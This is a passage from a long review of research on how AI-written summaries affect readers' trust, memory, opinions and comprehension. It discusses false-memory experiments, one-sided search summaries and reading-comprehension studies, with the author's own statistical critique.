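| AI | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| A person | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| A person with AI editing | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Participants got 35 of 98 right, or 36%, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. They recognised only three of the 33 AI-written abstracts, though they felt moderately confident in their guesses. One credited an AI abstract to "a well educated researcher", and another suspected AI because a human abstract reported no results. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and already dated, and a current one would probably write more smoothly.

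People who press a summary button already know that AI wrote the result, so it does little harm if they can't recognise AI writing. The finding matters mainly because the participants relied on fluency, jargon and the presence of numbers, which are also poor clues to accuracy. They didn't have the papers, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed a false claim.

In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, knowing that AI had written an abstract barely changed readers' trust in it. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the AI-written abstracts averaged 0.51 among participants who were guessing who wrote them and 0.54 among those who knew. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing the writer raised trust even when the writer was AI, but their averages support this only for the human and edited versions.

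### Summaries of an event the reader has seen

People who already know the source should be better at spotting a mistake. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested people who had watched a short video a day or two before reading about it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that first looked at the errors AI makes when summarising videos. The researchers used two 25-second animations in which a red car turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each animation five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words.

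Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers considered central, and 12 of them added things that weren't in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Someone who read one of these summaries without seeing the video would have had no reason to ask about a collision.

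Rates from two clips and one instruction are weak evidence about web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have missed the collision in at least nine of its ten attempts, yet it came first in Vectara's ranking of article summaries. That ranking doesn't count omissions, but a model can evidently do well with text and very badly with video.

The second part of the study concerns the misinformation effect, in which information that people receive after an event changes what they report remembering about it. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People estimated higher speeds when the question used the verb "smashed" than when it used a milder one such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

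Four years later, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran a series of experiments with 1,242 participants, most of whom saw slides of a car and a pedestrian. Some participants then received a false detail, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign, and did worse on later recognition tests. The false detail had more effect when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), which Loftus co-wrote, explains that false memories resist correction because people sincerely believe they are recalling what happened. *False memories to fake news* (2026) describes how the word "misinformation" has become closely tied to politics and social media since 2016, but its older sense includes an honest mistake in a summary.

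Sim and colleagues used the same two signs in a pair of nearly identical animations, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign. The main analysis included 328 people, according to the most detailed account, by Khusainov (2026) in the Russian outlet Medical Insider. Each person watched one animation and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. Some believed that AI had written the summary, and others that a professional transcriber had. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the animation.

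After an accurate summary, 83.6% of participants chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. Participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, so they had not forgotten the video in general.

### How much of the gap is damage

Sim and colleagues compare a misleading summary with an accurate one, and reports of the experiment mention no group that read nothing before the test. The 39-point gap may therefore combine harm from the misleading summary with help from the accurate one. If 65% of people would have remembered the sign without a summary, the accurate summary added about 19 points and the misleading one removed about 20. If 80% would have remembered it, the misleading summary caused nearly all of the gap.

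It is also unclear how many memories changed. Some participants probably replaced a correct memory, and some guessed. Others probably had no memory of the sign to lose, because they had forgotten it or never noticed it, and took the answer from the summary. With roughly 160 people reading each version, 44.8% is too close to 50% to rule out chance, although SmarterArticles calls it "worse than a coin toss".

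Believing that AI had written the summary did not clearly protect readers. Of the people who read a misleading summary, 46.3% answered correctly if they thought it came from AI and 43.4% if they thought it came from a person. With about 80 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes the label as offering "zero cognitive defense", a stronger claim than the data support. Participants' trust in AI and how often they used chatbots made no significant difference either, but Khusainov cautions that this doesn't prove that attitudes to AI never matter.

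Another news report contains an error that readers can notice unaided. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) states that everyone who read a misleading summary misremembered the detail, but also reports that 44.8% got it right.

The experiment differs from reading a page summary in several ways. The researchers edited the wrong sign into a summary that ChatGPT had written, so the test doesn't measure the effect of mistakes that models make on their own. A reader is also more likely to notice a missing collision than a changed road sign. Participants read the summary and answered the questions in the same session, the timing at which Loftus's team had found that false details had the most effect. They also couldn't replay the video, whereas someone who summarises an open page can scroll down to check it.

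Most importantly, the participants had seen the event, whereas many people who summarise a page have not read it. They have no memory of the page for the summary to distort, so they believe the page says whatever the summary says, including any errors. If people often fail to reject a false detail about something they watched two days earlier, readers with nothing to compare it with are unlikely to do better unless they open the source.

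### False details about a text

Two other experiments used written sources. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short unrelated task, they were split into five groups, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. One group read an honest AI summary of the article, and another read a misleading one. Two more groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The fifth group did neither, which provided a comparison that the road-sign experiment seems to lack.

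In a study described in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations led to significantly higher rates. People in both misleading groups also retained less true information and were less confident in what they remembered. Each group had only 36 people. The researchers also told the model to mislead participants, so the false details may have been more persuasive than accidental ones.

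*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 432 people that tested possible remedies. Participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory and affected how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

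*Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by Spearing and colleagues, covers two safeguards. Some participants actively looked for errors in the report, and some watched body-camera footage of the incident. Spearing and colleagues found both safeguards "largely effective" but describe the protection as partial. People can evidently resist some errors if they know to look for them or check the original evidence.

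### One-sided summaries and readers' opinions

A summary can also mislead through what it includes and leaves out, even if the source supports each sentence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 American adults looked at a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same 12 results in random order. Four were about benefits, four were about harms and four were neutral.

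A control group of 396 saw only the results. The other four groups, of about 400 people each, also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and excerpts on the page, and was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries therefore contained no information that the control group couldn't read in the results.

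The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards the side it favoured, compared with the control group. The unit is d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Their attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| How likely they were to use or support it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
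| Related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 is modest and would move an average person to about the 60th percentile of the control group. But the two kinds of summary shifted attitudes in opposite directions. Readers of the benefits summary ended up 0.77 points more favourable on the six-point attitude scale than readers of the harms summary, although both groups had the same 12 results.

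Only the summaries of harms clearly affected intentions or policy views, so these effects are less general than the paper's abstract implies. A summary's position on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Harms summaries shifted attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17), but the difference for benefits summaries could be due to chance.

Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as those without one, despite having 100 more words to read. They probably paid less attention to the results, including those that covered what the summary left out. But participants couldn't click on any result and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the shift in opinion would last after further reading or until the next day. GPT-4o had also been instructed to write one-sided summaries. An ordinary summary of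 the same results would probably mention both benefits and harms, and might change opinions very little.

Readers who say they distrust AI summaries can still be influenced by them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) ranked AI summaries below user reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as their rankings indicated, and it often affected people who had marked it as unhelpful. A warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, because these readers were already sceptical and didn't realise the summary had affected their judgement. Researchers also can't find out how much a summary influences readers just by asking them.

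### An experiment with real errors

No experiment described here combines natural errors, ordinary web pages and free access to the source. Researchers could start such an experiment by generating summaries with the summary buttons in real browsers, then selecting those with an unsupported claim, omission or overstatement that could change a reader's decision.

Participants would then use the pages to make a practical decision, such as which phone contract to choose or whether to ask a doctor about a treatment. One group would get only the page, another the page with the browser's original summary, and a third the page with a corrected summary. The page-only group would show how people decide without a summary, and the corrected version would help separate the effect of the error from the effect of having a summary. Everyone could scroll and search freely, and nobody would tell them to look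 for mistakes.

Software could record whether each participant reached the passage that exposes the error. The researchers would then ask participants to make a decision, explain it and list any statements they had doubted. They should wait a week before questioning some participants, because an earlier test could strengthen memory or prompt doubts.

Only a minority of the summaries each participant sees should be faulty, or participants will grow more suspicious than they are at home. The researchers could then multiply the share of errors that readers miss by the rate at which browsers make them. If one summary in ten had a consequential error and readers missed 80% of these errors, about eight summaries in a hundred would leave a reader misinformed. If letting readers consult the page freely cut the share of missed errors to 20%, about two in a hundred would.

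## How much readers understand straight after a summary or outline

Readers can learn less from an error-free summary than from the full page, because the summary contains less, but they can also learn more if they would have got lost in the full text. Comprehension tests can show which is more common, but Joshi and Vogel point out that few studies of AI reading tools measure comprehension or reading time.

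Some studies that measure understanding straight after reading compare people who read a summary with people who read the full text, while others compare two summaries. Only the first kind can show what readers lose by not opening the page.

### Summaries and outlines against the full text

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) compares both summaries and outlines with the original text. The researchers recruited Americans aged 18 to 22 in March 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed results from 195 people, after excluding 33 who had scored very low on at least two quizzes or taken an unusual amount of time.

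Each person read five passages from practice papers for the ACT, an American college-entrance test. They read one passage in each of these conditions, in random order:

- the passage alone;
- a summary by GPT-4, which replaced the passage;
- an outline in which GPT-4 had grouped the full passage under headings that the reader could open and close;
- the passage with a tutor chatbot that answered questions about it;
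- the passage with a Socratic chatbot, which discussed the passage by asking the reader questions.

Participants read for as long as they wanted, then answered the passage's ten multiple-choice ACT questions without looking back at it. If a question referred to particular lines, they saw only those lines.

Etkin and colleagues divided people by their scores on the passage they read without AI. The weaker group scored below the median, and the stronger group scored at or above it.

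| What participants read | Weaker readers (71 people) | Stronger readers (124 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 44.9% | 82.5% |
| Summary only | 55.4% | 66.5% |
| Outline with full text | 60.0% | 72.4% |
| Passage and tutor chatbot | 56.2% | 75.1% |
| Passage and Socratic chatbot | 63.0% | 76.3% |

Every tool seems to have helped the weaker readers and harmed the stronger ones, as Etkin and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. But the way they formed the groups would have produced much of this pattern even if the tools had done nothing. The researchers suggest that weaker readers struggle to find the main points in a long text, while stronger readers miss the detail and nuance that a summary removes. This explanation is plausible, and it would support both sides of the argument about summaries.

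### Why the weaker readers seemed to gain

Etkin and colleagues used the same quiz score to sort people into groups and as the baseline for measuring improvement. A score on a ten-question quiz depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as a familiar topic or a good guess. On average, the weaker group had been unlucky on that passage and the stronger group lucky. Because luck doesn't carry over to the next passage, the weaker group's scores would tend to rise and the stronger group's to fall even without any AI tools, an effect called regression to the mean.

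In an extreme case, 100 readers have exactly equal ability and average seven out of ten, but their scores vary from quiz to quiz. A researcher labels everyone who gets six or less on the first quiz "weak" and everyone else "strong". On the second quiz, both groups will average about seven, so the "weak" readers will seem to have improved and the "strong" ones to have got worse.

Real readers differ in ability, so on a second passage their scores would move only part of the way towards the average. The average score for the passage alone, across both groups, was 68.8%. Suppose each group keeps 40% of its distance from that average. The weaker readers would then score about 59% on a second passage without a summary or outline. Their 55.4% with the summary is slightly below that, and their 60% with the outline is barely above it. The stronger readers would fall to about 74%, so the summary would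 have lowered their score by about eight percentage points, not 16.

The 40% is only an illustration. To find the real figure, the researchers would have needed to give everyone a second passage without AI. But the tutor chatbot results suggest the effect was large. Using the chatbot was optional, yet the weaker readers scored 11 points higher when it was available, slightly more than they seemed to gain from the summary.

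Etkin and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation, −0.785, between people's unaided scores and how much the tools helped them. This has the same flaw, because they measured the help by subtracting the unaided score from the aided ones. Anyone who was unlucky on the unaided passage therefore seems to have been helped more. If people kept 40% of their distance from the average score when they went from unaided to aided reading, the correlation would be about −0.7 even if the tools affected everyone equally.

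### Grouping readers by an earlier test

Most participants had taken the ACT or the SAT, another college-entrance test, one to five years earlier. Grouping people by these scores avoids the problem, because luck on the old tests is unrelated to luck on the unaided passage. Etkin and colleagues converted ACT scores to the SAT scale, split the test-takers at the median and put those who had taken neither test in a third group.

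The last column below is a calculation from the paper's averages. It combines the original weaker and stronger groups, weighted by their sizes.

| What participants read | Lower SAT (71 people) | No SAT or ACT (53 people) | Higher SAT (71 people) | Everyone (195 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 66.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| Summary only | 61.5% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Outline with full text | 67.3% | 61.9% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
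| Passage and tutor chatbot | 66.9% | 61.7% | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| Passage and Socratic chatbot | 71.7% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% |

With this grouping, weaker readers no longer gain from summaries. All three groups scored lower with the summary than with the passage, but the drop was statistically significant only among people with higher SAT scores (d = 0.35). The outline made no significant difference to any group. Only the Socratic chatbot produced significant gains, among people with lower SAT scores and people who had taken neither test.

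The summary lowered scores by about nine points among the higher scorers and about five among the lower scorers. With 71 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference between those drops. The study is reasonable evidence that summaries reduce comprehension, but weak evidence that they harm good readers more than poor ones.

The study also provides little evidence about people who find reading very difficult, because even its lower SAT group averaged 1,131 points, which is above the national average. A summary might still help someone who can't get through the passage at all, such as some of the dyslexic readers who value these tools. But dyslexic adults in Yu and colleagues' small pilot also answered fewer questions correctly after reading a simplified text that removed information.

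### What the summary cost and what it saved

Across all 195 people, replacing the passage with a summary reduced the average score from 68.8% to 62.5%, or about two-thirds of a question on a ten-question quiz. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistics gives a margin of error of 3 to 10 percentage points for the loss. Etkin and colleagues reviewed the AI responses and found no apparent hallucinations, so the loss probably came from what the summaries left out rather than from false statements.

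People understood a little less after reading the summary than after reading the passage. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, people knew the answers to about 58% of the questions after reading the passage and 50% after reading the summary. Summary readers therefore knew about 86% as many answers as passage readers, close to the 90% that RivieraKid guessed on Hacker News.

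The 86% is probably too high, because participants could answer some questions without the summary, using general knowledge or the lines they saw during the quiz. The ACT questions also don't test whether readers enjoyed an author's style or changed their minds about the subject.

RivieraKid also guessed that a summary takes a tenth of the time. Etkin and colleagues expected summaries to save time, but they do not report how many minutes were saved. They do report that weaker and stronger readers spent similar amounts of time on the passages. People who spent longer reading did not benefit more, except with the Socratic chatbot, where those with longer sessions gained slightly more. Without knowing how many minutes the summaries saved, it is hard to judge whether the time saved justified a loss of six points.

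The conditions for reading only the passage were fairly realistic. Participants could stop whenever they liked and earned $10 an hour, with a $6 bonus for the top 5%, so some of them probably skimmed. The summary therefore did worse than even reading by people with only a modest reason to try. A student in an exam year might lose more by relying on summaries.

The outline did much better, averaging only 0.9 points below the passage alone. The margin of error runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about two, so the outline could have slightly lowered or raised scores. Etkin and colleagues had expected headings to improve comprehension, partly because research from 1989 found that headings helped people recall a text. Some readers may have lost the benefit by leaving sections closed. The result still supports the case for tools that organise a page without removing any of it.

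GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably choose the important details better. But any short summary will always leave out some points that questions about the whole passage cover.

### A summary before, during or after reading

A reader in a browser can use both the summary and the full page. In their master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti tested whether the order matters. They gave 36 Chinese-speaking adults three articles of about 1,300 words each, on subjects such as gene editing and why cities are hotter than the countryside. Twelve people read only the articles. The other 24 also received AI summaries of about 250 words, one before reading, one during and one afterwards.

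After a short break, everyone wrote down what they remembered of the article and then answered 14 multiple-choice questions. People with summaries got 59.8% right, compared with 51.0% for those without. Most of this advantage came from articles where the summary appeared first.

| When readers saw the summary | Time on the summary | Time on the article | Correct on points in the summary | Correct on all questions |
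|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 133 s | 6.7 min | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| During reading | 100 s | 7.2 min | 56.8% | 53.3% |
| After reading | 70 s | 7.7 min | 64.1% | 56.2% |

The total time was about nine minutes in each case, but people who started with the summary spent more of it on the summary and less on the article. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that an early summary shows readers what to look for and how the parts fit together. A summary that readers open halfway through may interrupt them.

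Part of the advantage comes from the extra time people spent on the summary when it came first. When Profeti and Pinzauti accounted for this time, the gap between seeing the summary before and after reading shrank by 23% on the questions the summary covered, but remained significant.

The benefit was narrow. The timing of the summary made no meaningful difference on questions about points that appeared only in the article, so an early summary did not help readers understand the rest of the text. It also did not help them explain the article in their own words. Their written accounts averaged 5.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 5.4 for people who had no summary.

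The quiz also favoured people who read both texts, because they saw many of the tested points twice and the summary had already highlighted those points as important. Outside an experiment, readers don't know whether a summary includes the points they will need. The size of the overall advantage is also very uncertain, because the group without a summary had only 12 people.

Many people accepted a false statement from a summary even though they had also spent about seven minutes reading the article. Profeti and Pinzauti put two false statements in each summary and used them as wrong answers in the quiz. People who read the summary as a paragraph chose an average of 0.58 of these two wrong answers per article, while those who read it as bullet points chose 1.06. Profeti and Pinzauti think separate points are harder to connect to their source, so readers forget where a claim came from. Each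 format had only 12 readers, so it's too early to conclude that bullet points are worse.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) had participants read passages about the natural and social sciences, then either reread them, review a ChatGPT study guide or work through a guide with blanks to fill in. Neither guide led to better overall test scores than rereading, although participants enjoyed both guides more.

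But people who filled in the blanks did better on the questions that matched those blanks, and they were less overconfident about how well they had understood the texts. Readers who fail to fill in a blank have direct evidence of a gap in their knowledge, which a finished summary doesn't give them.

Given these results, reading the summary first is probably better for someone who mainly needs to take in an article's key points, provided they go on to read the article. Eaton's advice to read first and generate a summary afterwards has a different aim. Eaton wants students to practise deciding what matters, and they miss that practice if they see a summary first.

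### AI texts against human-written ones

Three other studies did not include a comparison with the full source. They test how well different short texts convey information, so they can help readers choose between summaries but not decide whether to rely on one instead of the full source.

The largest study is *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, 193 American adults read about 500 words on the Seattle general strike of 1919, either adapted from a University of Washington blog post or written by GPT-4o. The AI group answered more of the five factual questions correctly (d = 0.48), which would put its average member at about the 68th percentile of the other group.

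That comparison was unfair to the blog post's human writers, who did not know what would be on the quiz. Karell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the quiz questions and answers and told it to include the information readers would need. They acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI.

Their second experiment, with about 1,900 people, was a fairer comparison. Participants read about the strike and about student protests that began in California in 1968. For the human-written versions, the researchers lightly edited Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI versions. ChatGPT drafted questions that readers could answer from any of the texts, and the researchers chose three for each event. The advantage for the AI versions was the same size as in the first experiment.

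Since every version contained the tested facts, the difference probably came from the writing. The AI versions tended to have shorter sentences and scored better on two standard measures of readability. A Wikipedia article also serves many purposes, and some of its detail may distract a reader about to take a short quiz. The results suggest that rewriting a text clearly can improve comprehension if the rewrite keeps the important facts. They don't show how often summaries keep those facts, because the researchers made sure every version in the study included them.

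The experiments are also closer to a test of chatbot answers than of a browser's summary button, because GPT-4o wrote about the events in response to a general request instead of summarising the human-written texts.

Karell and colleagues also had GPT-4o write versions with a conservative or liberal slant. Readers of either slanted version did better on the quiz than readers of Wikipedia, so a good score on factual questions doesn't mean that a reader got a balanced account. Telling people that AI had written the text did not reduce the benefit.

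A smaller study, *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026), points in the opposite direction. In it, 101 business students at the University of California, Riverside, each received one of three summaries of the same topic, either a text by ChatGPT, a podcast-style recording from Google's NotebookLM or a text by human experts. Average scores on an immediate quiz were 6.49 for the AI text, 7.21 for the AI recording and 7.31 for the human-written text.

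Johal found no statistically significant effect of format on immediate comprehension. But the gap between the two written summaries is equivalent to about d = 0.44 in favour of the human text, nearly as large as the advantage Karell and colleagues found for AI. With 41 people reading the AI text and 32 the human one, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The pattern changed when Johal tested the students again about four hours later.

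These two studies give no reason to expect AI summaries to be generally clearer or less clear than human ones. Karell and colleagues covered two historical events and Johal covered one topic, so a single well-written or badly written summary could have affected the results considerably.

### Summaries made for one reader

A chatbot can also adapt a summary to its reader. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who had no medical training. Each person first read three plain-language summaries published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research to assess the evidence for treatments. For each of three other Cochrane reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, and the model then wrote a summary based on their questions.

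Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 out of 12 with Cochrane's summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Education, health literacy, age and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would do better with them.

Personalisation may not explain the improvement. Participants discussed the research with the chatbot before they read its summary, and that conversation could have produced much of the gain, as the results for the Socratic chatbot suggest. The AI summaries also differed from Cochrane's in length and writing style. Everyone read the Cochrane summaries first, so they had more practice with the test when they reached the personalised ones. Scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

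In a separate test, Chan and colleagues looked for drawbacks by having five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. Without a reader's profile, the abstract supported 97.6% of GPT-5.2's simplified claims. That share fell to 95.2% when the model received a profile as a list of facts, and to 92.3% when it received the same profile as a first-person story.

The explanations that the model added from outside the abstract were less reliable. A check against excerpts from the medical literature confirmed 64% of them without a profile, 51% with the list of facts and 49% with the story. The check used only five excerpts, so an explanation could fail it and still be true. But a tailored summary tends to include more of what the reader asked for, and some of that has to come from outside the source.

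The story also led some of the smaller models to introduce or strengthen bias about protected groups. This happened in 6.5% of summaries by Qwen3-4B, the highest rate, and in none by GPT-5.2. People who want a simpler explanation can avoid some of these risks by telling the tool what they don't understand, without describing who they are.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including simplicity, how well they suited the reader and how faithful they seemed to the research. But these ratings had almost no relationship with comprehension scores.

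## What readers remember later, and how deep their knowledge is

How much readers remember of a text days later depends partly on how they thought about it. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues explain in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* that people remember information better when they think about its meaning and implications, because this connects it to other things they know. Each connection gives them another way to recall it. For example, someone who reads that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and works out why missiles so close to Florida alarmed Washington, can later recall the fact from the geography or the politics instead of having to remember it in isolation.

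Putting a text into one's own words requires this kind of thinking. Recalling it without looking back also strengthens memory. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, students often know this but don't test themselves, because self-tests take time to prepare. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, calls such exercises "desirable difficulties", which make studying feel less smooth but improve long-term retention. A finished summary leaves the reader less of this work to do, because the model has already chosen the main points and reworded them.

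The disadvantage of reading only a summary could therefore grow or shrink over time. People forget many of an article's details within days. If they remember only the gist, a summary may have given them most of what they would have kept from the full article. A quiz straight after reading, like the one Etkin and colleagues used, can't show whether the disadvantage grows or shrinks.

### Pupils tested three days later

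Kreijkes and colleagues at Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research ran a delayed test in seven English secondary schools in 2024. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14–15 and analysed results from 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words for 10 to 15 minutes each, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

For one passage, every pupil had a GPT-3.5 Turbo chatbot that could define words, explain ideas or summarise key points. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers suggested ways to read actively with each method but did not tell pupils that a test would follow.

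The table gives the average scores three days later. Each group used the chatbot alone for one passage, so the fairest comparisons are within a group.

| What the test measured | Group 1, chatbot | Group 1, notes | Group 2, chatbot | Group 2, chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Understanding that required inference (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
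| Recall without any prompts (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better on all three measures after taking notes than after using the chatbot. The effect was largest for facts (d = 0.44), where they earned 54% of the marks with notes and 44% with the chatbot. It was nearly as large for inference (d = 0.38) and smaller for unprompted recall (d = 0.21). Even after taking notes, pupils recalled only about a tenth of the passage's ideas without a prompt.

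Taking notes while using the chatbot helped much less. The gains for facts (d = 0.13) and inference (d = 0.14) were barely statistically significant, and unprompted recall did not improve. Pupils wrote about 100 words of notes with or without the chatbot, so shorter notes don't explain the smaller gains. With the chatbot, they may have thought less about what they wrote, or copied some of it from the chatbot's answers.

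Pupils spent 1 to 1.5 minutes longer on a passage when they took notes, but time did not predict their scores. Familiarity is more likely to explain part of the gap in scores between note-taking and using a chatbot. About half of the pupils often or always took notes when they studied, while only about 15% used AI that often. More practice with a chatbot might narrow the gap.

The experiment can't show that the chatbot harmed learning, because it had no group that only read the passage. Kreijkes and colleagues left that group out partly because they assumed almost any activity would work better than passive reading. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, since a pupil who asks for a summary may think less about the passage than one who just reads it.

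GPT-3.5 is very old, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy. A newer model would give better explanations without necessarily making pupils do more of the thinking.

These results seem to conflict with those of Joshi and Vogel, who found no clear benefit from writing notes instead of receiving AI summaries, even after 24 hours. But the school experiment had far more participants, so it could detect a smaller benefit. Its pupils also took notes on a whole passage for at least ten minutes, while Joshi and Vogel's participants made only three notes per text.

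### How well people judge their own learning

Pupils who compared the chatbot with notes enjoyed the chatbot more and found it easier. They also rated it more helpful for understanding and learning the text, although they remembered more after taking notes. They didn't think they had performed better with either method.

In one group, 42% of pupils preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, while the rest had no preference or weren't sure. Kreijkes and colleagues report that "most" preferred the chatbot, which is true only of the pupils who chose one of the two. In the other group, 51% preferred the chatbot with notes and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone were that it did the work for them.

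Readers may think they have learned a text when it is very easy to follow, as a clear summary is. Klopukh's master's thesis at the University of Maryland compared rereading with using two kinds of AI study guide, one finished and one with blanks to fill in. It also measured how well people judged their own understanding. Neither guide led to better results than rereading on the memory questions.

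The thesis distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in these judgements. Absolute accuracy is how close a reader's estimate comes to their real score. Relative accuracy is how well a reader can tell which texts they understand best. Suppose a student expects 90%, 80% and 70% on three chapters but gets 70%, 60% and 50%. The student is overconfident by 20 points each time, but still knows which chapter most needs another look.

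People who filled in the blanks did better on both kinds of accuracy than people who reread or used the finished guide. A reader could get some of the same benefit by closing a page summary and trying to restate it.

All of Klopukh's participants read the full passages first, so the thesis is about using summaries to review a source, not to replace it. Its abstract mentions no delay before the test, so the results are weaker evidence about retention than those of the school experiment.

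AI can also give readers more practice, which helps them remember. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* cites a study in which knowledge retention was 89% among people who practised with AI-written questions and 73% among those who didn't. But if the more diligent students chose to practise, the questions caused only part of that gap.

In interviews for *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), one participant said that an AI tool built to require more thought "made me think more deeply", while another felt the ordinary version gave "too many details". The pupils' mistaken ratings are a reason not to treat these impressions as evidence of learning.

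### Advice based on links and on AI answers

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) asked people to learn about an everyday topic and then write advice for someone else, to judge how deep their knowledge was. The paper contains seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Some reports, including Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research* (2025), give four experiments and more than 4,500 people because they describe an earlier version.

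In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, across the experiments, people who used AI spent less time learning and said they learned fewer new things. They put less thought and time into writing their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person.

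This difference could be partly due to Google and ChatGPT giving people different information. Melumad and Yun therefore held the information constant in an experiment with 1,979 people, again about gardening. Each person could enter only one query, and everyone then received the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Those who saw the summary still developed shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures.

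People might also have taken ChatGPT less seriously than Google, so a further experiment compared Google's ordinary search results with its AI Overviews, this time with advice on living more healthily. The pattern was the same. Other participants, who had not done the research themselves, then rated the advice. According to the paper's abstract, recipients were less likely to adopt advice from people who had learned from AI.

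Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people in which ChatGPT gave links to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of them, and the ChatGPT users again had shallower knowledge than people who used web search. Since most never opened a source, the experiment is weak evidence about readers who do. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research, thinks that following the links or checking facts would provide some of the benefits of a web search.

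The abstract and these news reports give the direction of the differences but not their size. The experiments were large enough to detect differences so small that few readers would notice them in their own learning. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, a difference of about d = 0.12 would be statistically significant.

These experiments all concern search-result summaries and chatbot answers. Melumad and Yun attribute the shallower knowledge to people no longer having to find and combine sources. Someone who uses a browser's summary button has already found a page, so they skip less of that work, but they may still miss the practice of identifying its main points.

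### Less knowledge or less effort?

Short advice doesn't prove that its writer knows little. Someone may know ten things about growing tomatoes and mention only three, especially if they are paid the same either way. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

A Slashdot commenter suggested that a brief explanation can be a sign of better understanding. But if the AI users' advice had simply been better focused, recipients would probably have been at least as willing to follow it.

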